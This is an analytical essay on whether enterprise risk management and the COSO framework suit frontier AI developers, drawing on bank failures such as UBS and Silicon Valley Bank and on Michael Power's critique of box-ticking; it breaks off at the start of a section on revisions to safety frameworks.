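# Critiques of enterprise risk management and the limits of COSO as a model for AI risk

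## Enterprise risk management and its use as a model for AI companies

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks in one system, overseen by its board and tied to its objectives. A company without ERM tends to leave exchange-rate risk to its treasurer, lawsuits to its lawyers and fire risk to its insurance buyer, and nobody assesses the risks together. Under ERM, the company puts these risks on one list, rates them on the same scales and reports them all to the same directors. The best-known template comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body funded by associations of accountants and auditors. Several researchers have argued that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should adopt controls of this kind. European and Californian rules now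 push them partway towards doing so.

### From accounting fraud to enterprise risk

COSO dates its founding to 1985, when five professional associations set it up to sponsor a national commission on fraudulent financial reporting. James Treadway, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, chaired the commission, which became known as the Treadway Commission. COSO published its framework, *Internal Control*, in 1992 and updated it in 2013. Internal control means the checks, approvals and records that keep an organisation's activities within set rules, such as a second signature on large payments. After a run of corporate scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of US public companies to certify their internal controls and outside auditors to attest to them. The 1992 framework became the accepted standard for both.

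By then COSO had engaged the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to write a broader framework. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) included the whole internal control framework and added strategy, risk appetite and a company-wide view of risk. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation says it will accept in pursuit of its objectives. COSO defined ERM as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors ...". Under this definition, they apply the process when setting strategy and throughout the enterprise to identify events that could affect the organisation, keep risk within its appetite, and obtain "reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of entity objectives".

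COSO was fairly candid that "reasonable assurance" is weaker than it sounds. It sorted objectives into four groups: strategic, operations, reporting and compliance. ERM can give reasonable assurance that a company will meet its reporting and compliance objectives, because these are within its control. Strategic and operational objectives also depend on outside events, so COSO promised only that management and the board would learn in good time how much progress the company was making towards them. It added that judgement can fail, that two colluding employees can get round a control, and that management can override the whole system. Much of what people fear from AI depends on outsiders such as criminals, so it falls largely among the objectives for which COSO offered directors only timely information.

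COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) rearranged the 2004 material into five components, with twenty principles beneath them:

- governance and culture, which covers board oversight and the conduct a company expects of its staff;
- strategy and objective-setting, where the company defines its risk appetite;
- performance, the working core, in which staff identify risks, rate them, rank them and choose responses;
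- review and revision;
- information, communication and reporting.

COSO wanted executives to think about risk while choosing a strategy, because it believed the worst losses of value come from strategies that do not fit the organisation's mission or whose implications nobody considered. It also complained that people had mistaken the 2004 framework for a checklist or an inventory of risks. It weakened its promise further, saying that a company that follows the twenty principles can have a "reasonable expectation" that it understands its risks and "strives to manage" them.

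### One risk, from the register to the board

A hypothetical company is about to release an AI model that is good at writing software. A member of its security team points out that criminals could use the model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and attack hospitals with it.

The company enters this in its risk register, the central list of what might go wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an entry at an AI developer might include a named owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators to watch, and a plan with dates and resources. Here the owner is the head of the coding product.

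Under COSO's method, the company next rates each risk's likelihood and impact, first as if it did nothing (inherent risk) and then with its controls in place (residual risk). Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the product head gives the ransomware risk a 4 for likelihood and a 4 for impact, for a score of 16. The board's statement of risk appetite rules out any danger to the public that scores above 8, so the company has to respond.

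COSO lists four responses: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. Avoiding it would mean cancelling the release. Sharing it might mean buying insurance, which would cover the company's costs but not help the patients. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) does not count risk transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. The company decides to reduce the risk. It adds a filter that refuses requests for malicious code, and it checks the identity of heavy users. After some tests, the product head lowers the likelihood to 2. Severity stays at 4, so the residual score is 8, just within the company's risk appetite. The board's risk committee sees the risk as one coloured square on a grid of forty, and the release goes ahead.

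The outcome depends on the change from 4 to 2. If the product head had thought slightly less of the filter and written 3, the score would have been 12 and the release would have stopped. The directors can't tell from the arithmetic which number is right, and the person who chose it wants to ship the product.

### The three lines model

The usual remedy is to divide the work between people with different interests. The Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's five sponsors, publishes the standard version, the three lines model, which it last revised in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use it.

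In the ransomware case, the product head and the engineers are the first line. They build the model, own the risk and install the filter. The second line is the risk team and, usually, the lawyers. They lend expertise but also challenge what the engineers tell them, asking what justifies the 2, who tried to get round the filter and for how long. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board, typically through its audit committee. The auditors would check whether the risk team asked those questions and whether the tests measured what the rating is based on, then tell the board how far to trust the 8. They would not normally rescore the ransomware risk themselves.

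The model is nearly universal in some industries. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022 there was no public evidence that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted it. The technology companies did have risk and audit teams, but these dealt mostly with matters such as litigation and reputation. Schuett recommended that they also cover harm to society. The laboratories would have to build most of the structure from scratch.

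Schuett reviews several criticisms of the model. Critics say that companies have tended to reward the first line for profit over caution, and that the second line often lacks the independence and knowledge to challenge it. They also say that when several groups are responsible for catching risks, each can assume that another will do it. Schuett takes these criticisms as reasons to implement the model well, but acknowledges that no high-quality study has tested whether it lowers risk. COSO plays only a small part in the proposal, which lists its 2017 framework as one of several tools that the first line might adapt.

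### Users of AI and developers of AI

COSO has also published guidance on AI, but it is meant for organisations that use AI, not for frontier developers. In *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, written for COSO, Calagna, Cassidy and Park (2021) of the accounting firm Deloitte apply the twenty principles of COSO's 2017 framework to AI adoption. The risks they list include biased data, unexplainable outputs and stresses on society, but the consequences they name are the company's own: damage to reputation, lost shareholder value, fines and lawsuits. In a survey they cite, more than half of adopters were slowing their adoption because of such risks. Calagna and colleagues thought that better risk management would be more prudent than "tapping the brakes".

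COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) returns to the 2013 internal control framework and applies its 17 principles to eight kinds of use, including matching invoices to purchase orders and summarising new regulations. COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner and that staff treat its outputs as claims that need checking. Frontier developers appear as vendors, and COSO warns that a company buying a model can see little of its training data, its updates or the controls behind it. This is sound advice for buyers, but it leaves open what vendors should do.

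*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) addresses the vendor's side and identifies the third line, internal audit, as an obvious first step. Based on public information, frontier developers seemed to have no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit. They had safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they would assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models, and the leading frameworks included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause would cost a developer a great deal, so the people deciding have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was keeping its commitments. They could also give whistleblowers somewhere to go. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that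 it is only as good as the auditors.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as whether monitoring would catch the ransomware gang) or the governance above it (such as whether the right people approved the release). Findings about a model cost the most and become outdated fastest, because users keep discovering new ways past its refusals. Findings about governance are cheap and stay valid longer, but they reveal little about whether the filter works. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists, since outsourcing the whole job would mean sharing very sensitive information. They also doubt that the annual cycle usual in other industries can keep up with AI,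 where training compute doubles about every six months by the estimate they cite.

Campos and colleagues propose the most complete framework. It starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer must not exceed. The developer translates this into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. Once the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguard must meet the control threshold, or development stops. In their hypothetical example, once a model scores 60 percent on a hacking benchmark, the developer must reach a specified level of security, which is meant to keep the yearly chance of damage on the order of $500 million below 1 percent.

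*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* cites COSO's 2017 document for organisational matters: a senior manager who owns each risk, a senior committee that decides on risks, and a fast way to raise the alarm. The quantitative methods come from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They work forward from an initial fault to its possible consequences, work backward from an accident to its possible causes, and estimate the probabilities along the way. Aviation also supplies the model for a hard limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

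I would not want a reader to pass over the gap between that limit and COSO's risk appetite.

Under COSO, management sets the risk appetite and the board concurs, so the company decides how much risk to accept. An aircraft manufacturer cannot raise aviation's risk limit, which is set on the public's behalf, just because a new aircraft looks profitable. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit for AI too, and treat a limit chosen by the developer as a stopgap. They also admit that present methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk under the tolerance. The parts from COSO can therefore be used now, while the parts from aviation and nuclear safety, which would constrain a developer more, cannot be fully applied until better methods exist.

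### What the law asks for

Developers of general-purpose AI can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet duties under the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. Signatories write a safety framework and follow it. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code's eighth commitment also requires them to decide who is responsible for assessing whether they manage large-scale risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can use an internal team or an outside firm for the assessment.

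California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, draws on national and international standards, and ensures through internal governance that staff carry all this out. Neither text makes COSO's framework compulsory, but both rest on the idea that a company with documented processes and clear responsibilities will be safer.

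### The argument in three premises

The case for treating ERM as a model for frontier developers is seldom explicit. It can be reconstructed as follows:

Premise 1: ERM reduces severe losses in the organisations that adopt it.

Premise 2: Outsiders can tell real risk management from paperwork.

Premise 3: AI risks are similar enough to the risks ERM was built for.

Conclusion: If frontier developers adopt ERM, and outsiders hold them to it, severe harm from AI becomes less likely.

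The premise about losses concerns severe losses, so a finding that companies with ERM earn steadier profits or borrow more cheaply would not show that ERM prevents disasters.

Outsiders need to be able to recognise when risk management is only paperwork, because regulators in the EU and California rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017 but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

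The proposals are most cautious about similarity. Schuett warns that evidence from other industries might not carry over to AI companies, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk standards specific to AI predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. They also contrast two meanings of risk. General management standards treat it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards treat it as the probability and severity of harm to people. COSO's definition is of the first kind. Under that definition, the invented company's staff could correctly give the ransomware risk a low impact score if an attack on a hospital would do little harm to the company's finances or reputation.

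## Whether risk management reduced losses at banks and other firms

Banks are the natural place to test whether ERM reduces severe losses. Their business is taking risks, and regulators had pressed them for years before the financial crisis to measure and control those risks. In 2007 and 2008 many banks lost very large sums from the same causes, so researchers could check whether banks with better risk management lost less.

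### Eleven firms at the end of 2007

In the autumn of 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries asked eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms how their risk management had performed. They published their findings in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

Most of the losses came from US subprime mortgages, especially through collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds, in this case mostly bonds backed by subprime mortgages, and divides the income into slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first and reach the highest, called super-senior, only after all the others have lost everything. Rating agencies gave super-senior slices their top grade, AAA, and some firms kept very large amounts of them without understanding how far their value could fall.

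Other firms saw the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while they could still afford to. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, the firms that fared better distrusted the ratings and had their own staff assess the underlying loans. Once the trouble started, they were more likely to sell a small part of their holdings to find out what price the rest would fetch. They charged trading desks for the cash those desks might need in a crisis, and some looked at the full size of a position as well as statistical estimates of its risk. Managers at the firms that did worse relied on a few measures and didn't question the assumptions behind them. Some assumed that the price of a AAA slice of a CDO would be as stable as that of a AAA corporate bond, although CDOs were too new to have much of a price history.

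This evidence supports the premise, but the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged how well each had managed its risks. Knowing that a firm came through well makes it easy to find "robust dialogue" among its executives. Early sales are better evidence because whether a firm made them doesn't depend on the supervisors' judgment. The supervisors also found firms that had recognised the extra risk and accepted it. Acceptance is one of COSO's four legitimate responses, so a company can follow the method correctly and still take a risk that leads to losses.

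The supervisors warned that the turmoil was not over and that their findings were provisional. Lehman Brothers failed six months later. By the time the Senior Supervisors Group published *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the crisis had hit nearly all major global financial institutions, and most had needed some form of assistance. Any advantage the better firms had at the end of 2007 was seldom enough to get a large institution through 2008 without assistance.

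Many firms had still not fixed the weaknesses that the supervisors had described in March 2008. Twenty firms graded themselves against the recommendations that regulators and industry groups had issued since the crisis began, and mostly reported full or partial compliance. The supervisors thought these grades "too positive". Several senior managers admitted that their boards had misperceived the risks their firms were taking. Employees who brought in revenue also had more influence than those who were supposed to restrain them.

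### What the controls at UBS missed

The losses at the Swiss bank UBS are unusually well documented. The bank's regulator opened an investigation in January 2008 and required UBS to conduct its own inquiry, which the bank summarised in a report to shareholders that April. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Super-senior CDOs accounted for about half of that.

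UBS had most of what COSO's framework calls for. The board kept a conservative risk appetite, and the bank limited how much risk each business could take and required prior approval for certain transactions. Senior executives relied on stress tests, which estimate losses under bad market conditions, and internal auditors investigated the investment bank many times. Under these controls, UBS repeatedly turned down requests from its investment bankers to raise risk limits and to make particular loans to heavily indebted companies.

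UBS's risk controls did not stop it from building up super-senior CDOs, because its measures showed almost no risk in them. The bank relied heavily on value at risk (VaR), an estimate, drawn largely from past prices, of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. By the start of the crisis, it held about $50 billion of super-seniors. In *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, Salmon quotes UBS's statement that it had bought $20.8 billion of these from other firms. For the largest group, the trading desk typically bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. A statistical analysis of past prices had suggested this would be enough, so the desk treated the positions as fully hedged.

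Suppose the desk held $1 billion of these securities and had protection against the first 3 percent of losses, or $30 million. If the securities lost a fifth of their value, the protection would pay $30 million and UBS would lose the other $170 million. UBS reported positions to its senior managers net of hedges and counted positions like this one as completely hedged, so the $1 billion would not have appeared in their risk reports. A limit on the face value of the holdings would have exposed the problem without anyone needing to predict how CDOs behave, but UBS had no such limit for most of its businesses.

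Several people at UBS could have objected to the CDO desk's strategy. The risk controllers who approved the hedges looked at one transaction at a time, usually after the desk had already acquired the securities. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that UBS might have set a limit if it had reviewed the whole strategy as a new line of business. According to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), UBS conceded that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the desk even as its subprime holdings grew. Internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA slices of CDOs could suddenly lose their protection against losses. The committee asked for a thorough study of the investment bank's positions, but it arrived after the crisis had begun.

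In March 2007 the same committee rejected a proposal for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet. Meanwhile, UBS's research analysts were publishing material that pointed to a worsening subprime market, including an investor presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. According to Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008), the CDO desk ignored its internal analysis of the market in the second quarter and bought billions of dollars more, while its managers asked for higher limits.

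The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken ruinous risks for their bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions "relied on the presumed robustness of UBS's risk management and risk control". The bank also let its traders borrow internally on cheap, uniform terms, partly because managers believed the risk controls were sensitive enough to make stricter pricing unnecessary. Confidence in the risk system was therefore one reason UBS did without cruder limits, which would probably have worked better.

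### Studies of many banks

One bank cannot establish what risk management does on average. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year on the strength and independence of its risk function. The score combines six facts:

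- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They measured tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Across all banks and years, this was 4.7 percent.

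Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between banks, was associated with about 11 percent lower tail risk in those years, though Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of the crisis effects. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with 5 to 13 percent lower tail risk, depending on the method. With that reduction, the average fall on a bad day would have been 4.1 to 4.4 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

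That is a modest gain, measured over about thirteen bad days a year on the stock market, and it does not show whether a bank is more likely to survive. The sample excluded the investment banks Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns because they were not bank holding companies. Banks with high scores also appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but this link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

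One objection is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire strong risk managers, in which case the risk managers might contribute nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this with the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks chose their controls to suit their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their controls most afterwards. Instead, they had weaker risk functions than other banks in the following decade and did not catch up, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable and shapes both the risks it takes and its controls.

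Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about its culture. Tail risk was still lower after years in which the bank's risk management score was higher. But a bank might also change its attitude, perhaps after a scare, and cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, although Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Strong risk functions probably helped reduce risk themselves. But if a bank's attitude to risk accounts for much of the pattern, a law that makes a reckless company appoint a powerful risk officer will achieve less than the raw comparison between banks implies.

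Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined which features of governance in 2006 were associated with better share returns and profits at up to 372 US banks from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Neither having the chief risk officer on the executive board nor having a separate risk committee made a significant difference to returns. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors did significantly better, and those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse.

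People who want an independent risk function at AI companies could reasonably cite this finding, because it fits the theory that a chief executive who is chasing growth has reasons to overrule a risk officer. But Aebi and colleagues had data on reporting lines for only 85 of the larger banks. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks could have strongly affected the result. Aebi and colleagues also say that they had no valid way to rule out other differences between the banks as the explanation.

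There is even less evidence on the three lines model as a whole. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it lowers risk. The bank studies cover the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee, but they do not measure whether internal auditors were effective or whether the three groups worked better together than apart. UBS had traders, risk controllers and internal auditors in roughly the arrangement the model recommends. Its auditors came closest to giving the right warning, but nobody acted on it in time.

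### Why firm value is the wrong measure

Much of the research on ERM outside banking is about whether it makes companies more valuable. In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) studied 117 listed US insurers and found that those with ERM were worth roughly 20 percent more, measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. They identified which insurers had ERM by searching company filings and news for phrases such as "enterprise risk management" and "chief risk officer".

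The appointment of a chief risk officer is weak evidence of how a company manages risk. A company can appoint one to please its regulator while the traders keep the power, a possibility that Ellul and Yerramilli treat as their main rival hypothesis. In their sample, 40 percent of banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them had one by 2008, so the appointment cannot explain why some of those banks did so much worse than others in the crisis.

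McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, used a better measure, Standard & Poor's ratings of insurers' risk management, which its analysts based on what the companies did. Firm value rose with the rating across the lower grades, which the researchers associate with traditional risk management, but did not rise further at the grades they associate with ERM. So the large premium that Hoyt and Liebenberg found may come from competent risk management in general and have little to do with combining all risks in one system. Bromiley, McShane and colleagues (2015), in *Enterprise Risk Management*, reviewed the wider literature and found that researchers disagreed about what ERM was and measured it in different ways, with mixed results.

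Even a solid link between ERM and firm value would be weak evidence that ERM reduces severe losses. Investors pay for expected profits, and a company can raise its profits for years by taking a risk that has not yet gone wrong. Before the crisis, for example, analysts generally considered UBS's balance sheet one of the best among its peers. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years, so investors may have seen little value in those functions until they were needed. Market value also excludes harm to non-shareholders, unless the company expects to pay for it. A frontier developer could therefore become more valuable by adopting ERM without making the public any safer.

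### Was ERM badly applied?

Defenders of ERM reply that the banks were at fault in 2008, not the method. On this view, UBS did not practise ERM properly, because proper ERM would have shown the board all of the bank's subprime exposure.

Considerable evidence supports the defence that firms applied ERM badly. The supervisors described specific practices, such as looking at the full size of positions and valuing securities independently of the rating agencies, and found that some firms had followed them and lost less. UBS had no full picture of its subprime holdings and approved hedges for securities it already owned. Both were failures by the standards of COSO's own framework, under which a company should look at its risks as a whole. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, disputes the defence and argues that the design of ERM itself is at fault.

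The defence that failed companies applied ERM badly can fit any result. If a bank survives, its ERM worked, and if it fails, the failure proves that it did not really practise ERM. A judgement that a company applies ERM badly is useful only if it is made before the loss. By that standard, UBS is a difficult case for the defence. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission called the bank's failure to assess and limit the relevant risks a "grave omission", but it did so "with the benefit of hindsight". It also found that it could not attribute the write-downs to "obvious errors" in the bank's risk management and control processes, and acknowledged that supervisors had missed the danger too.

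Even if the defenders are right about every bank, it would still matter that so many large, closely supervised companies applied ERM badly. Medical researchers often include patients who did not take their pills when they calculate a trial's results, because doctors need to know what happens to the people who get the prescription. Similarly, a government deciding whether to require ERM at AI companies needs to know what happens at companies that adopt it, including those that adopt it poorly.

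Silicon Valley Bank comes closer to meeting the test, because its supervisors had criticised its risk management before it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. This is among the oldest risks in banking. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

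In April 2022 the bank's managers responded to a breach by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This reduced the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. The product head in the ransomware example had at least some tests to support lowering a likelihood from 4 to 2. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of that year.

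It is fair to say that Silicon Valley Bank applied ERM badly. In May 2022 Federal Reserve supervisors formally criticised its board oversight, risk management programme and internal audit function, which are most of what ERM relies on to catch mistakes. When the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. But its risk limits had shown the breach, as designed, and the supervisors had correctly identified the weaknesses. Neither the managers nor the board reduced the risk, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had been too slow to make them do so. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

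## Michael Power's critique and the problem of box-ticking

Michael Power of the London School of Economics has argued since 2004 that modern risk management makes box-ticking harder to spot, because it rewards organisations for producing evidence that they managed a risk. Box-ticking means that staff complete the documented steps of a control without the control changing any decision. Most people who want to judge a frontier AI developer have to look for it using only what the company publishes, whereas the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank could tell that its risk management was poor because the law let them inspect the bank from inside.

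### Blame and secondary risk

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) separates primary risk, the danger itself, from secondary risk, the danger of being blamed for it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that investors find out and sue the auditor. Power thinks organisations have been moving their effort from primary to secondary risk, and that each has sensible reasons for doing so.

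The argument starts with reputation. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil storage unit, at sea. Calculations suggested that this would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organised a boycott of Shell's petrol stations, and Shell lost money. Executives at other companies concluded that almost any matter, however small, could do great damage if the public took it badly, so they felt they had to manage almost everything.

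An organisation that expects blame writes procedures and keeps records of staff following them, so that it can later prove it acted properly. Staff begin to worry about departing from the procedures and give less attention to the dangers the procedures are meant to control. They also become reluctant to put honest opinions in writing, because an opinion can turn out to be wrong. Power gives the example of university references. Academics protected themselves by writing blander references, so employers learned less from them and hired consultants to look into candidates instead. Each academic acted reasonably, and Power says that each regulation is likewise reasonable, but that together the rules lead people to hide their candid judgement. No organisation can easily abandon these practices on its own, because it would be the only one without records when something went wrong.

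In the ransomware example, the product head who lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 is well protected against secondary risk. The register lists an owner, a filter and some tests. If criminals attack a hospital, the company can show that it followed its process, even if the filter was nearly useless.

Power's evidence for a general shift is thin. Power looked through twenty years of two accountancy magazines and noticed that risk management became a regular subject only in the mid-1990s. These observations, which Power calls "impressionistic", suggest that accountants were writing more about risk, but they don't show that anyone was giving less attention to primary risk. Power also acknowledges an objection: for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation, primary risk and reputational risk may be the same. A frontier developer could be in that position if everyone traced a disaster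 to its model. The two risks differ when harm is hard to trace, as it would be if a ransomware gang secretly used three companies' models.

### Risk appetite and the audit trail

In *Organized Uncertainty* (2007), Power describes how organisations turn open-ended uncertainty into risks that somebody can manage, by giving each worry a name, an owner and a place in the records. *The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone, 2010) draws on the book for the idea that ERM makes "the inner life of organizations observable" to outsiders. An auditor can check that an entry for ransomware exists and that its owner reviewed it on time, but has nothing to check for a worry that nobody has named.

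After the financial crisis, Power criticized COSO's approach more directly, arguing in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that the security ERM provides is "at best limited to certain states of the world" and at worst illusory.

Power criticizes COSO's approach to risk appetite, in which a company sets a limit, measures its risks and acts when they exceed it. *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, Eight to Late's summary of Power's essay, compares this to a thermostat. But a sales team and an audit team want different amounts of risk, a bank and its regulator may differ even more, and a single figure hides these disagreements. Power wants managers to treat risk appetite as a continuing debate among people with different values, and to include ethics and incentives in that debate. In the ransomware case, the board had ruled out any score above 8, and the product head arrived at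 exactly 8. The directors would probably have learned more from hearing the product head and the security team argue about how much danger to hospitals was acceptable.

Power also criticises the "logic of the audit trail", a preference for controls that leave documents for an auditor to inspect. Completing the documents is hard work, but Power calls it "a cognitively comfortable world" because staff can feel that they have met a recognised standard. Imagining what else might go wrong is less comfortable and never finished. UBS fits this description fairly well, since confidence in its risk controls was one reason it had no cruder limits.

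Power also objects that ERM treats each company in isolation. Each company builds controls into its own units, and nobody examines how its troubles connect with those of other companies. In 2007, a bank could have had a complete register of its own mortgage risks and still not have known how many other banks would need to sell similar securities at the same time.

Some of this criticism applies better to common practice than to COSO's text. Power also wrote a paper with David Martin, chief risk officer of the investment firm AllianceBernstein, arguing that ERM at financial institutions does not work and could create new operational risks. According to Risk.net's *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, they defined ERM as purely quantitative. COSO defines it more broadly and allows companies to describe risk appetite in words. Power answers that accountants designed ERM around controls,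 so companies that adopt it will tend to multiply controls and documents whatever COSO intended. Researchers can test that claim by observing those companies.

### What ERM changed at three companies

Arena and colleagues followed three companies in Italy, identified by pseudonyms, from 2002 to 2008 and held 41 interviews with 23 managers. All three companies said they practised ERM.

At Phoedrus, a gas company, ERM began because the parent company asked for a risk map. In 2003, the internal auditor sent managers a list of 26 risks to score, but never repeated the exercise or updated the results. The only visible sign of it was a line in internal control reports that "the enterprise-wide risk analysis has been carried out".

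Cicero, a telecommunications company, hired a chief risk officer who followed COSO's 2004 framework closely. The workshops stopped after the first year, leaving managers with an annual questionnaire and a report. The head of management control, whose unit analysed risks to the budget, replied "What is ERM? Should I know it?" when interviewers asked how that work related to ERM.

ERM did change decisions at Virgilio, an automation company that had recently faced an investigation into alleged illegal payments. Managers had to express each risk as an effect on profit. Their budgets had to include any event that was more likely than not and would cost more than a set amount. Risk staff in each business unit challenged the figures, and the controller held a central reserve against large risks that the units had left out. Managers' incentives also reflected how much profit was at risk. One manager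 said that being forced to budget for risks had made people realise that "some targets are at risk".

These cases support Power's claim that ERM can satisfy an auditor without affecting anyone else. They also complicate it, because Phoedrus and Cicero did manage their main risks. Phoedrus had a safety and environment unit whose findings went into its investment plans. Cicero's security department assessed threats with a list of about 130 questions and negotiated its spending with top executives. Managers ignored ERM largely because they thought the specialists were already managing the important risks. ERM at Phoedrus was box-ticking, but the company did not neglect safety.

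Later research by Arena and Arnaboldi with another colleague suggests that the outsider's job is even harder. According to a summary in the LSE Business Review (2018), the long periodic exercises that list a company's key risks tend to have little relevance for line managers. Informal "risk talk" may matter much more to them, but it can go unnoticed, so the most useful part of risk management may also leave the least evidence.

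Arena and colleagues acknowledge that three companies are too few to establish how common any of this is. They do not claim that Virgilio forecast its risks better, and they suggest that linking risk to budgets may encourage opportunism. Virgilio's method would also be hard to transfer to a frontier developer. Virgilio's managers took risks seriously because the risks threatened profit, but a ransomware attack on a hospital might barely affect the profit of the company whose model the criminals used. The developer would have to tie budgets and bonuses to harm outside the company, which is much harder to measure.

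### The case for keeping records

Defenders of ERM can reply, and it seems rightly, that nobody can be held to account without records. Because Silicon Valley Bank had a written limit and a documented model, the Federal Reserve could show that the bank's managers had made a breach of the limit disappear by changing an assumption in the model. If the bank had relied on its treasurer's judgement instead, examiners would have had only their own opinion to set against it.

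Power's remedies would give outsiders less evidence for judging an organisation. In 2004 Power wanted organisations to experiment more, use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, question their own control systems and stop punishing honest mistakes. The public would have to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out badly, though Power still wanted "outright rogues" dealt with. In 2009 Power recommended learning from business continuity management, in which specialists from different fields plan how to keep an organisation running through a disaster. Power admitted that the earlier proposals might seem "very idealistic". They are more attractive for doctors or teachers, whose judgement most people have reason to trust, than for a product head who wants to ship.

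Power's later work allows for this reply. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, still argues that audit trails tend to reproduce and expand themselves, but says that accounting and auditing are "not inherently value-subverting" and may add value. A record's value depends largely on whether someone else could use it to check the decision. For the ransomware filter, a log of who tried to defeat it, for how long and how often they succeeded would be more useful to an outsider than the score of 8.

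### How developers revise their safety frameworks

Safety frameworks ought to be useful records of this kind, since outsiders can compare what a developer did with what it promised. But developers revise their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much of that revision developers disclosed to readers.

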